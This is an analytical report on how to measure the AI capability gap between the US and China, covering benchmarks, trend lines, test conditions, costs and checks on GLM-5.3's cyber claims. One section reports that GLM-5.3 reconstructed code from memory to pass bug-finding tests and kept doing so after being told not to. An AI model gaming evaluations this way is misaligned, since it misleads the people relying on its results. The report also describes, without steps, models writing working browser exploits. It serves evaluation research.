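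In May, CAISI fitted separate trend lines to each country's frontier models, using results from 16 benchmarks, according to NIST. The American line rose faster, which the news site The Decoder reported under the headline *China is falling behind in the AI race*. This is a real conflict with the Artificial Analysis trend, since both compare the two countries' best models on a broad range of tasks.

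### Ceilings and new versions

When a test's scores stop at 100, the gap in scores can shrink even if the follower gains nothing on the leader. For example, if the leader always has four times the follower's odds of solving a task, the gap still narrows as both scores approach 100.

| Time | Leader | Follower | Difference | Difference as a share of the leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 38% |
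| One step later | 90% | 69% | 21 points | 23% |
| Two steps later | 95% | 84% | 12 points | 12% |

The leader nears the top of the scale first and has less room to improve, so the follower gains more points from the same progress. The gap in scores could therefore reach a record low after each step forward. CAISI's ratings avoid this effect because they are based on odds and have no upper limit.

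Introducing a harder test has the opposite effect. Stanford HAI gives the example of GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, which seemed to be one percentage point apart on the knowledge test MMLU but nine points apart on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The ARC puzzles show the same effect between models from different countries. In ARC Prize's September 2026 results, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was four points behind GPT-6 on the original ARC-AGI, 22 points behind on ARC-AGI-2 and almost 97 points behind on ARC-AGI-3.

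An index that replaces its tests as they become saturated can therefore show a gap that narrows gradually and then suddenly widens. For example, an index might average two tests. On the first, which is nearly saturated, the leader scores 96 and the follower 95. On the second, they score 60 and 40, so the leader is ahead by 10.5 points overall. If the index's owner replaces the first test with a harder one, on which the models score 40 and 25, the lead becomes 17.5 points. A chart that joins the two versions would show the follower falling further behind even though neither model changed.

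Artificial Analysis probably changed the tests or the scoring behind its index between July and October 2026. Kimi K3 scored 57 in July, while its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 55 in October, and Moonshot's newer model is unlikely to have been worse. Both models were three points behind the leader, but this doesn't establish that the gap stayed the same, because the two scores probably weren't measured the same way.

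Item response theory handles new tests better because it accounts for their difficulty. But a new test can still change the ratings if it covers a skill in which one country's models are weaker.

scaling01 checked whether the 0-to-100 limit explained China's faster progress on the Artificial Analysis index. He or she converted the scores to log-odds, which removes the limit, and found that Moonshot and Z.ai had still improved faster at their peak than the American companies. With the leading scores around 60, the limit on the total would not have had much effect anyway. This check can't rule out saturation entirely, because a total of 60 can be an average of tests near 95 and tests near 25, and the conversion applies only to the total.

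The mix of tasks is a likelier explanation. In July the index gave heavy weight to agentic and short coding tasks, where Chinese developers had improved most. scaling01 points out that these skills are attractive targets for developers because they are highly visible and suit training by trial and error. The faster trend may be real for those skills without extending to the mathematics and puzzles that count for more on other leaderboards.

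### One release can bend a trend line

Only models that set a new record for their country belong on a frontier trend line, so each line has few points and a single release can change it a lot.

GPT-4 is the extreme case. Epoch AI found that it led the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that no model since has led for much more than three months. While the top American score stayed flat, Chinese models kept improving. In Epoch's scores, Alibaba's Qwen-14B was about 14 points behind GPT-4 in September 2023, and Yi-34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, was about nine points behind in November. The gap in points was shrinking quickly, but China's lag in months kept growing until a Chinese model passed GPT-4 in May 2024.

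In CAISI's data, the American line ends with a similar jump. GPT-5.5 was rated 261 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, which was released 11 weeks earlier. A very strong model at the end of a line makes the whole line steeper, so CAISI's chart exaggerated the divergence if GPT-5.5 was a one-off rather than the start of a faster American pace.

Ordinary measurement error can determine whether a gap appears to be closing. Suppose the trailing country has released five record-setting models, six months apart, whose true scores lie exactly on a line rising 12 ECI points a year. If the last model's measured score is 2.5 points too high, the fitted line rises 13 points a year instead. If the leading country is gaining 12.5 points a year, that error makes a growing gap look like a shrinking one. An error of 2.5 points is about the half-width of Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3.

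scaling01's trends for individual companies on the ECI show how sensitive such lines are in practice:

- Anthropic gained 25 points a year with Mythos Preview included and 18.1 without it.
- Z.ai gained 16.2 points a year.
- OpenAI gained 14.3 points a year.
- Moonshot gained 13.8 points a year.

Including Mythos Preview adds almost seven points a year to Anthropic's pace, which is more than the difference between Moonshot's pace and Anthropic's pace without it. The choice of companies matters just as much. Z.ai was gaining on OpenAI by 1.9 points a year, so it would need over two and a half years to close a five-point gap. But it was losing ground to Anthropic, with or without Mythos Preview. A Chinese company can therefore be catching up with one American leader while China as a whole is not catching up with the United States.

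The projected Chinese lead on the Artificial Analysis index is no more stable. scaling01's national trend lines cross in late 2027, but the lines for individual companies show Moonshot overtaking Anthropic in February 2027. Since OpenAI was on almost the same path as Anthropic and Google was already behind the Chinese companies, the company lines would put China ahead months earlier than the national lines, even though both come from the same scores. Those scores are reasonable evidence that Chinese developers had been improving faster on that index since autumn 2025, but poor evidence about when, or whether, China will take the lead.

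## Which models and test conditions should represent a country?

On 3 December 2026, the best American closed model scored 368 on the index that Raschka used. The best Chinese open-weight model scored 337, and the best American open-weight model scored 323. China was therefore 31 points behind the United States or 14 points ahead, depending on which American model represents the United States.

### Open-weight against closed is not China against the US

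Many published gaps compare the best closed model, usually American, with the best open-weight model, usually Chinese. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry measured how far GLM-5.3 trailed the leading closed models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag for open-weight models in general at about 4.4 months, based on METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete.

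When the best open-weight model is Chinese and the best closed model is American, the lag between them is an upper limit on China's lag, because China's best model is at least as good as its best open-weight model. This does not hold when the best open-weight model is American, as Llama 3.1-405B was in mid-2024, because the comparison then includes no Chinese model.

In the Arena ratings that Stanford HAI reported for March 2026, the best closed model had a rating of 1,503 and the best open-weight model had 1,454, a gap of 49 points. ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464, so China's top model cannot have been open-weight. The national gap was 39 points, and using open-weight models to represent China would have overstated it by about a quarter.

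The two comparisons usually give similar results because most leading Chinese developers publish their weights. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, link this to government support for open source and to American chip controls, which increased the value of models that anyone can run and adapt. They note that Z.ai and Moonshot both moved from hybrid strategies to more open ones. Their evidence is mostly about timing, so it doesn't prove that the controls caused the shift. Whatever the cause, a company can stop publishing its weights. If Moonshot kept its next model closed, the open-weight gap would probably widen even though China's position hadn't changed.

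Developers often launch an open-weight model before publishing its weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and UK AISI / CAISI tested it between those dates. The wait was longer for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from October to 4 November. A lag measured to the day the weights are published, like Raschka's, includes this delay.

### Chinese and American open-weight models

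China leads when only open-weight models are compared. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of these models and assigned each to the country where its developer is headquartered. On Arena, DeepSeek V3 overtook the best American open-weight model in December 2024, and China's lead had grown by January 2026. The Artificial Analysis index also shows China moving ahead in late 2024.

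Lambert and Brand plotted each country's best Arena rating to date, so the line can rise but never fall. A rating that was high by luck therefore stays in the record, and a country with more releases will have more such ratings. This might exaggerate China's lead slightly, but it is unlikely to have created it, since the other index also shows China ahead. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists eleven key open-weight releases from December 2024 to August 2026. Ten are Chinese, and the other is OpenAI's gpt-oss.

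China took the lead in downloads about seven months after it took the lead in ability. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American models had 723 million, according to Lambert and Brand. Alibaba's Qwen accounts for 942 million of the Chinese total, and many of those downloads are of small models far from any frontier. Among large models, two American ones, GPT-OSS 120B and Nemotron 3 Super, reached 17 to 20 times the download target for their size, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 fell well short of theirs.

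Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, narrowed the American deficit. In Amazon's published results (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on eight of nine public tests but lost to it on all three of Amazon's held-out tests. CAISI found the same pattern with DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, which did better on public tests than on an American tester's private ones.

Contamination could explain part of the reversal. Kimi's widest lead in percentage points, 63.3% to 46.2%, was on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where its answers seemed to reflect the test's hidden rules. But Amazon also drew its private tasks from its own businesses, and it may have built Ergo for that kind of work. Only an outside tester with fresh tasks could separate these explanations. Amazon's main private coding test is still informative about Kimi, which Amazon had no reason to favor. Kimi scored 58.6% on that test, a little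 above GPT-5.5's 55.3% and far below Claude Opus 5.5's 85.3%.

### When does a restricted model count?

scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview, or an early version of it, from 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but gave access only to trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, explain that this was to give defenders a head start before attackers had similar models. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. scaling01 thought Fable 5 was probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview, with extra safety training.

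The US reached this level in February, April or June, depending on the rule. The choice greatly affects the forward-looking lag. scaling01 projected that China's best models would reach Mythos Preview's score of 161 on the Epoch Capabilities Index by 7 March 2027.

| American starting date | Event | Months until 7 March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic's staff can use the model | 12.4 |
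| 7 April 2026 | Limited release | 11.0 |
| 9 June 2026 | Public successor | 8.9 |

Fable 5, the public model, scored 160. On scaling01's trend, Chinese models gain one point about every six weeks, so they would lag behind that score by about seven and a half months.

Kimi K3's backward-looking lag is the same under all three rules, because K3 matched only American models older than Mythos Preview. For the same reason, CAISI could limit its May chart to publicly released models without changing DeepSeek V4 Pro's eight-month lag. Leaving out a strong restricted model can still change the slope of the American trend line.

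Restricted models start to affect the backward-looking lag once a Chinese model reaches their level. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports a match on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 dates from June, so the lag is about four months if it ends at Kimi's October launch and about five if it ends when Moonshot published the weights.

### Models that nobody outside has tested

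Developers in both countries finish models before they release them, and outsiders rarely learn how long before. If American developers hold a model for h_US months and Chinese developers for h_CN months, then

lag between finished models = lag between released models + h_US − h_CN

If American companies wait six weeks to release a finished model and Chinese companies wait two, a five-month lag between public models means an actual lag of about six months. If both wait equally long, the lag stays at five months. scaling01 suggested that more thorough American safety testing could add about a month, and argued in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their most capable models because of legal uncertainty. Anthropic had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before releasing it, but the release was unusual, so it is a poor basis for an average.

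Much less is known about unreleased Chinese models. Country News' *Chinese startup unveils world's largest open AI model* cited a Reuters report in July that MiniMax was developing a model with 2.7 trillion parameters, for release as soon as the third quarter. That would make it slightly smaller than Kimi K3, but a parameter count is not a test result. Moonshot must also have had a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that was better at writing exploits than the published one, because it deliberately reduced that ability before release. Neither fact is enough to estimate h_CN, and any claim about either country's secret models is a guess, even when the public scores are precise.

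### Test conditions that can move a score

A model's score also depends on how the tester runs the model. CAISI published its test conditions for GLM-5.2 in enough detail for readers to work out which ones might favour one country.

Each model had a budget of one million "weighted" tokens per task on PortBench and CTF-Archive, and half that on SWE-Bench Verified. CAISI calculates the total as

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × new input + 0.02 × all input

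A model that works in steps rereads its record of the task at every step, so its total input can be many times its new input. Suppose it writes 300,000 tokens, receives 400,000 tokens of new material and rereads enough to bring its total input to 15 million. It has used 692,000 weighted tokens: 300,000 for output, 92,000 for new material and 300,000 for total input. If it takes twice as many steps with the same output and new material, and its total input reaches 30 million, it has used 992,000 and is almost out of budget. A strict limit therefore hurts models that need many steps or a lot of text, while a generous limit hides that weakness.

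The only available check suggests that token budgets did not determine the result on short cyber tasks. AISI first allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then repeated the comparison with 50 million per task and a larger set of tasks. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

For tasks that require tools, CAISI ran every model in the same kind of simple scaffold, ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using a tool. A common scaffold prevents a model from scoring higher just because its developer wrote better software around it. It also removes an advantage that paying customers get, which can be large, since Semgrep's scaffold tripled GPT-5.5's bug-finding score. AISI expected its scores to understate open-weight models slightly because it did no tailoring to individual models.

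CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at reduced precision, storing each parameter in eight bits instead of sixteen. This halves the memory the parameters need but rounds them more coarsely. CAISI chose the eight-bit version because Z.ai seems to serve that version to users. The two Z.ai scores that CAISI reproduced suggest the rounding did little harm on short questions, but small errors would have more chances to add up on long tasks like PortBench.

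Mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without the Z.ai prompt, which contains no mathematical advice. It only asks for an explanation, a short exact answer and a level of confidence, so it may have helped mainly by making the answers easier to mark. Without it, GLM-5.2's 97.8% on one contest would have been roughly 88% to 93%, below Mythos Preview's 95.0%. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro have the same mathematics scores in July as in May, to the nearest percentage point, so CAISI probably did not rerun them with the new prompt. If so, using the prompt favoured China's GLM-5.2.

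CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without their system-level safeguards, the filters that run alongside a model and block dangerous requests. The public versions have these filters. All the models, including GLM-5.2, kept any refusals their developers had trained into them. Mozilla, by contrast, notes that the Artificial Analysis scores it uses for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are for the deployed systems, in which another model may answer instead.

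It is reasonable to test models with their filters off, which measures what a country's developers have built, or with them on, which measures what a customer can buy. CAISI's July comparison mixes the two, testing American models in a stronger form than the public gets and GLM-5.2 in the form that Z.ai serves. The mismatch matters most for exploit writing, which filters are meant to block, and hardly at all for school mathematics. Someone assessing the threat from criminals would want the opposite comparison, because criminals can remove the refusals from a downloaded model but still face the filters on a closed one.

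### What the same result costs

For each pair of models, AISI compared prices on short cyber tasks that both models solved every time, so that neither would look cheap just because it stopped early. AISI also estimated the cost of a 100-million-token attempt on its simulated network.

| Comparison | Opus | Chinese model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, per solved task | $15.17 | $6.12 | 2.5 |
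| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, per solved task | $12.50 | $0.28 | 45 |
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, per network attempt | $85 | $46 | 1.8 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, per network attempt | $85 | $1.19 | 71 |

The network attempts use equal numbers of tokens, so their cost ratios reflect only token prices. DeepSeek's cost advantage over Opus 4.5 is smaller per solved task than per token, which suggests that it needed more tokens for the same work, perhaps 60% more. GLM-5.2 seems to have needed about a quarter fewer tokens than Opus 4.6. These estimates are rough because the short tasks may involve a different mix of input and output tokens than the network attempts.

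DeepSeek V4 Pro looks much less remarkable next to a cheap American model. CAISI looked for American models that neither performed significantly worse than DeepSeek on public tests nor cost significantly more per token, and found only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. So the same Chinese model was either 45 times cheaper than its American counterpart or about the same price, depending on which American model was chosen to represent the country. GPT-5.4 mini is the better comparison for a buyer who needs only DeepSeek's level of ability, and by CAISI's figures both models scored 32% on cyber puzzles.

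Which of these two is cheaper also depends on the job. In May, a million tokens of new input cost $1.74 with DeepSeek and $0.75 with GPT-5.4 mini. For input the server had recently processed, the prices were $0.0145 and $0.075. A long task with a lot of rereading therefore favours DeepSeek, while a single question about a long new document favours GPT-5.4 mini. Prices also change quickly. At May's lowest rate, 100 million tokens from DeepSeek would have cost at least $1.45, so AISI's July estimate of $1.19 implies a price cut.

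Testers usually give each model the same number of tokens or attempts. Giving each the same amount of money instead could change the ranking. Suppose model A solves 60% of tasks at $15 per attempt and model B solves 40% at $6. With $15 per task, B gets two attempts. If its attempts are independent, it solves 1 − 0.6² = 64% of tasks and overtakes A.

But suppose B can never solve 40% of the tasks and solves each of the others two times in three. Its success rate on a single attempt is still 40%, and two attempts raise it only to 53%, so A stays ahead. METR found that GPT-5 always fails on some tasks, which makes this case more realistic.

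Costs averaged over all tasks need a similar adjustment for success rates. Amazon reported average costs of $1.41 per task for Ergo and $1.58 for Kimi K3.1 Pro on its private coding test, making Ergo about 10% cheaper. Dividing by the success rates gives $2.16 and $2.70 per solved task, making Ergo 20% cheaper.

### Equal scores and unequal capacity

How many answers a country can produce at once depends on its chips, which the price of a single answer doesn't measure. In the November 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If the two countries had equally good models that needed equal computing per task, the US could do about seven times as much work with them.

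The American advantage would fall to about 2.4 times if the Chinese model needed only a third as much computing per task, and rise to about 14 times if it needed twice as much. Prices are a poor guide to which case is closer to the truth, because they include profit margins and discounts as well as computing costs. scaling01 judged that Kimi K3 reasoned less efficiently than the American models.

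The shortage is unlikely to end soon. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and projected that the Chinese centre would remain far behind until at least 2028. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expected Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. In July, the shortage forced Moonshot to stop taking subscriptions for Kimi K3.

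Chinese models can still do a great deal of work on other countries' chips. Lambert and Brand found that on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, the Chinese share of traffic to leading open-weight models rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months. A California company that runs Kimi K3 on its own machines increases the use of Chinese models without giving China more computing capacity.

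## How can a new claim of catching up be checked?

When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said the model had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the cybersecurity benchmark CyberGym. It also opened a public register of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) concluded that China might be closing the gap in AI-driven cybersecurity. Several outside groups tested the model over the next three months, so the launch claims can now be compared with independent evidence.

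### State exactly what the developer claimed

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,507 real vulnerabilities that developers had already found and fixed in 188 projects. In the standard task, a model gets a description of a bug and the source code that contains it, and must write an input that crashes the program. An automatic checker runs the input on the versions from before and after the fix, and the model passes if only the earlier version crashes.

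A pass therefore means a model can confirm a bug someone has already described. It doesn't have to discover the bug or turn the crash into an attack. Z.ai describes the result as "vulnerability discovery" in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, but that term is broader than what the benchmark measures.

A pass doesn't prove that the model triggered the intended bug. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) examined a complete GLM-5.3 run. In one task, the model crashed a font program through a different flaw, and passed because the repaired version happened to fix that flaw too. Of 1,286 passes, Ding and Wu judged that 89 triggered the wrong bug and that 10 had too little evidence to tell. Without these 99, the score falls from 85.3% to 78.8%. An AI model made many of the judgements, and Ding and Wu say that someone else should validate them.

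They also found inconsistent materials in 338 tasks, or 22.4% of the benchmark. Some of these faults can lower a model's score. For example, if the "repaired" version still contains part of the bug, a correct input may crash both versions and count as a failure.

GLM-5.3's lead is small compared with these problems. Z.ai reported 84.5% for its own model, 83.8% for Fable 5 and 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lead over Fable 5 is 0.7 points, or about 11 tasks, and chance typically moves the difference between two scores by about 1.3 points on a single run of this length. Ding and Wu examined a run of GLM-5.3 that scored 0.8 points higher than Z.ai's, a difference about as large as the lead over Fable 5, so the fair reading is a tie. They did not audit the American models' passes, so nobody knows which model would lead if only the intended bugs counted.

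It is also unclear which American model GLM-5.3 tied with. Z.ai's table lists the 83.8% under Fable 5 "w/ fallback", meaning another model handles some requests. KrASIA, a business news site, attributes the score to Mythos 5. The same column shows 78.0% on ExploitBench, the test of building exploits from known bugs, where Claude Opus 4.8 scored 40.0%. A public model that passed offensive requests to a weaker one would be unlikely to do so well, so the cyber scores probably come from Mythos 5 or a version of Fable 5 without its filters. Z.ai also left out Claude Opus 5, which was already available in July.

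### What a count of findings leaves out

The register of 2,436 vulnerabilities is harder to interpret than the benchmark score because outsiders could examine only about 2% of the findings. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, only 53 had been disclosed as of 18 August. The other 2,383 were under embargo, a good practice that gives maintainers time to repair the software before attackers learn of the bugs.

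The register listed 1,097 findings as critical or high severity, though SC Media described them as "medium-to-high". Outsiders could not confirm the severity of the hidden findings. Like 360's count in June, the total leaves out false alarms and missed bugs.

Axios attributed the findings to Z.ai's GLM models in general, so the count is also not a result for GLM-5.3 specifically. Other organisations submitted most of the findings to the register. The security company Clouditera submitted 1,364, or 56%, and a laboratory at Tsinghua University submitted 325. These organisations' experts and tools may have contributed as much as the model did.

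Comparing vulnerability totals is pointless without a common baseline. Anthropic's Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, four times Z.ai's total. The two groups searched different software with different amounts of money and help, so this doesn't mean Mythos Preview is four times as good.

### Look for tests that separate the models

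Z.ai published the results on which GLM-5.3 trailed as well as those on which it led. This selection from the model card includes both.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, six hours | 4.5% | 15.0% | 28.4% | 33.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.0% | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.8% |
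| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 4.6% | 28.3% | 33.7% | 34.6% |
| DeepSWE | 46.2% | 66.9% | 69.7% | 72.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 54.7% | 62.5% | 63.9% | 64.5% |
| AutomationBench | 26.2% | 48.2% | 46.2% | 45.8% |

ExploitGym has 869 tasks that involve writing exploits for ordinary programs, Chrome's V8 engine and the Linux kernel. On both exploit tests, GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's score but remained well behind the two American models. So the near-tie on CyberGym applies only to reproducing bugs, not to writing exploits.

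The two versions of Terminal-Bench, in which a model works by typing commands, show that the measured gap can depend on a test's difficulty. GLM-5.3 was within a point of both American models on version 2.1 but more than five points behind them on the harder version 3.0. Its lead over its own predecessor was also larger on 3.0, at 24 points compared with seven on 2.1.

New models soon beat tests that earlier models failed. According to AISI, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 tied on three new simulated networks, and neither completed the hardest one. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in December that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest network AISI had built. A check that used only the three easier networks would have shown a tie and missed what the newest American models could do.

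### Add unseen tasks and other domains

Checking a bug-finding claim requires tasks that the model cannot solve from memory, which are hard to make. The security firm Irregular planted new bugs in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined.

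The new bugs were in existing programs, so a model that remembers the original code can notice that a line has changed without working out why the change is dangerous. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, because the memory is in the model's weights. A proper held-out test of bug-finding therefore needs unfamiliar programs as well as unfamiliar bugs. Irregular had also seen closed models spot bugs from memory, so the problem may inflate scores on both sides.

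In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even though Irregular had told it not to. A tester who looked only at the answers would have marked those runs as successes. Reading the records of a sample of runs is slow, but it can expose this kind of shortcut.

A claim of catching up may also rest on too narrow a test, and a broader test can help check it. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) has 920 tasks in which a model must find a vulnerability, prove it exists with an input that triggers it, and write a repair. Half of the projects have more than 613,000 lines of code. A tie on this benchmark would support a wider claim than a tie on CyberGym, but its bugs, like CyberGym's, come from public records and may be in training data.

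Outside security, GLM-5.3 was close to the leaders on at least one general index. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, compared with 61 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 63 for Claude Opus 5. That index leans towards agentic work, which was also GLM-5.3's strength in Z.ai's own results. It beat both American models in Z.ai's table on AutomationBench, which tests work across business apps. But Z.ai included no test devoted to research mathematics or unfamiliar puzzles, where earlier Chinese models had trailed badly, so those results can't settle a claim about general ability.

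### Equalise the conditions

Scores on CyberGym depend heavily on the scaffold, the software around the model. Tencent (2026) ran GLM-5.1 in its own multi-agent system and scored 84.0%, while Z.ai had reported 68.7% for the same model in Claude Code. Tencent's result came within half a point of the score that made news in August, even though GLM-5.1 is two versions older than GLM-5.3.

The security company NSFOCUS reported a score of 93.6% for GLM-5.2 in its own system, compared with Z.ai's figure of 77.2%. Both companies were advertising their products, and neither ran an American model in the same system. Even so, it is hard to give much weight to a lead of 0.7 points after seeing gains of 15 and 16. A tester should run both models in the same scaffold, then run each in the best scaffold available.

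Time limits can also favour one model. For ExploitGym, Z.ai set limits of two and six hours and adjusted them for each model's output speed, which it assumed was 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. At those speeds, GLM-5.3 can write about 828,000 tokens in two hours and Kimi K3 only 288,000, not counting time spent on tools.

A researcher comparing two models' ability would do better to equalise tokens than time. In two hours, GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks and Kimi K3 solved 36, a ratio of almost three to one. In six hours, Kimi K3 could write about 864,000 tokens, slightly more than GLM-5.3 could in two, and it solved 70 tasks, which reduced the ratio to 1.5 to one. The time limit might still matter to an attacker trying to exploit a flaw before it is repaired.

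### Report a profile, then leave tests out

A profile, such as the one CAISI made for GLM-5.2, gives a separate result and margin of error for each domain or skill. We can roughly do the same for GLM-5.3 using Z.ai's figures, if we treat the tasks as independent. GPT-5.6 Sol trails GLM-5.3 by 0.9 points on CyberGym, give or take 2.6, so either model could be slightly ahead. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.6 Sol leads by 18.8 points, give or take 3.9, which is too large a gap to be explained by chance.

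Anyone who wants a single cyber score should recalculate it with each test removed in turn. The scores here are simple averages of the three cyber tests in Z.ai's table.

| Tests in the average | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51.3 | 64.6 | 13 points |
| Without CyberGym | 34.7 | 55.1 | 20 points |
| Without ExploitBench | 49.7 | 58.7 | 9 points |
| Without ExploitGym | 69.5 | 80.1 | 11 points |

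GPT-5.6 Sol stays ahead whichever test we remove, so we can be fairly confident that it leads, but the largest estimate of its lead is more than twice the smallest. GLM-5.3 leads only if CyberGym is the only test used.

The more modest claim that GLM-5.3 outperforms Claude Opus 4.8 on the three cyber tests passes the same check, because GLM-5.3 beat it on all three and no choice of weights would reverse that order. Outside evidence also supports GLM-5.3's improvement on GLM-5.2. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

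### Give more than one lag

Epoch AI estimated GLM-5.3's lag in October with its cyber index, which applies the method of the Epoch Capabilities Index to security benchmarks alone. Mantell and Stewart give these scores:

| Model | Release or announcement (2026) | Cyber score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 | August | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 165 |
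| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | by October | 171 |

GLM-5.3 falls between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Barry put it six to seven months behind the closed frontier. That figure fits counting back from October, two months after GLM-5.3 launched. Counting back from the August launch gives about four to five months. Z.ai initially withheld the weights because of the security risk, so measuring to their publication would give a somewhat longer lag.

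Some of these scores are based on only a few tests. Suppose GLM-5.3's 160 came from two equally weighted tests, one giving 157 and the other 163. Depending on which test was removed, the model would match GPT-5.4 or score just above GPT-5.5, a difference of only a month or two in the estimated lag. Its distance from the leaders, however, would be either 14 or eight points. The estimate in months is steadier in this case because closed models improved so quickly that spring.

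Other evidence suggests different lags. On the Artificial Analysis index, GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead of GLM-5.3 and had been available since at least mid-July, so GLM-5.3 was at least a month behind at launch. Irregular's tests of multi-stage attacks suggest a longer lag, because GLM-5.3's results followed a progression that the firm had first seen in GPT-5.2, from December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3. But eight months is probably too long, because closed models were only beginning to make this kind of progress in December and may not have matched GLM-5.3's result until later.

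### Has the model passed a threshold?

A company that maintains a web browser needs to know whether attackers can already use a downloadable model to break into its product, so any of these lags is of little use to it.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox. Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox's security fixes before the update reaches users, and that code can reveal weaknesses in the old version. Using only information that was public at the time, GLM-5.3 built working exploits for all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each exploit cost about $1,000 in computing.

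The price excludes a lot of preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox research, including building the test environment. It spent about as much again on similar attacks on Chrome, which failed. Mozilla has since fixed another flaw that the attacks on the most recent Firefox versions relied on, so those attacks should be harder to repeat.

Ament and colleagues' test does not measure the gap between countries, because the published result covers only one model and includes no American score for comparison. It does show that a model months behind the frontier could do something browser makers need to prepare for.

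GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, 11 points behind the leaders. If a particular attack becomes practical at a score of 155, GLM-5.3 would have passed that threshold, but not if the attack needs 165. The 11-point gap doesn't show where the threshold is, so a defender has to find it by testing the attack itself.

A success in such a test is stronger evidence than a failure. Six successes on Firefox show that the attack is possible. The failures on Chrome came from one setup, and Ament and colleagues caution that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

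Judging which country leads in AI requires results across mathematics, software, science, professional work and unfamiliar tasks, with the best available model from each country tested under the same conditions. The Firefox result is alarming but narrow, and if an American model achieved the same thing, that would add nothing new about which country leads.

### Does the size of the lag matter?

AISI argues that the lag matters because it gives "advance notice" of when a capability will be available without the closed developers' protections. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. Anthropic gave selected defenders Mythos Preview in April so that they could find and repair bugs before a broadly similar ability became public. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 about four months later. If the lag had been one month, defenders would have had far less time.

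On this view, a steady lag is still a concern because attackers can gain dangerous capabilities from open-weight models even if China never gets any closer to the United States. AISI found that the gap had broadly held while open-weight models became more capable.

Others think the exact number of months doesn't matter much. Uren agreed with a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He took it to mean that governments can no longer confine powerful offensive AI to benign users. If so, organisations need to improve their defences now, whether the next open-weight model is four months behind or eight.

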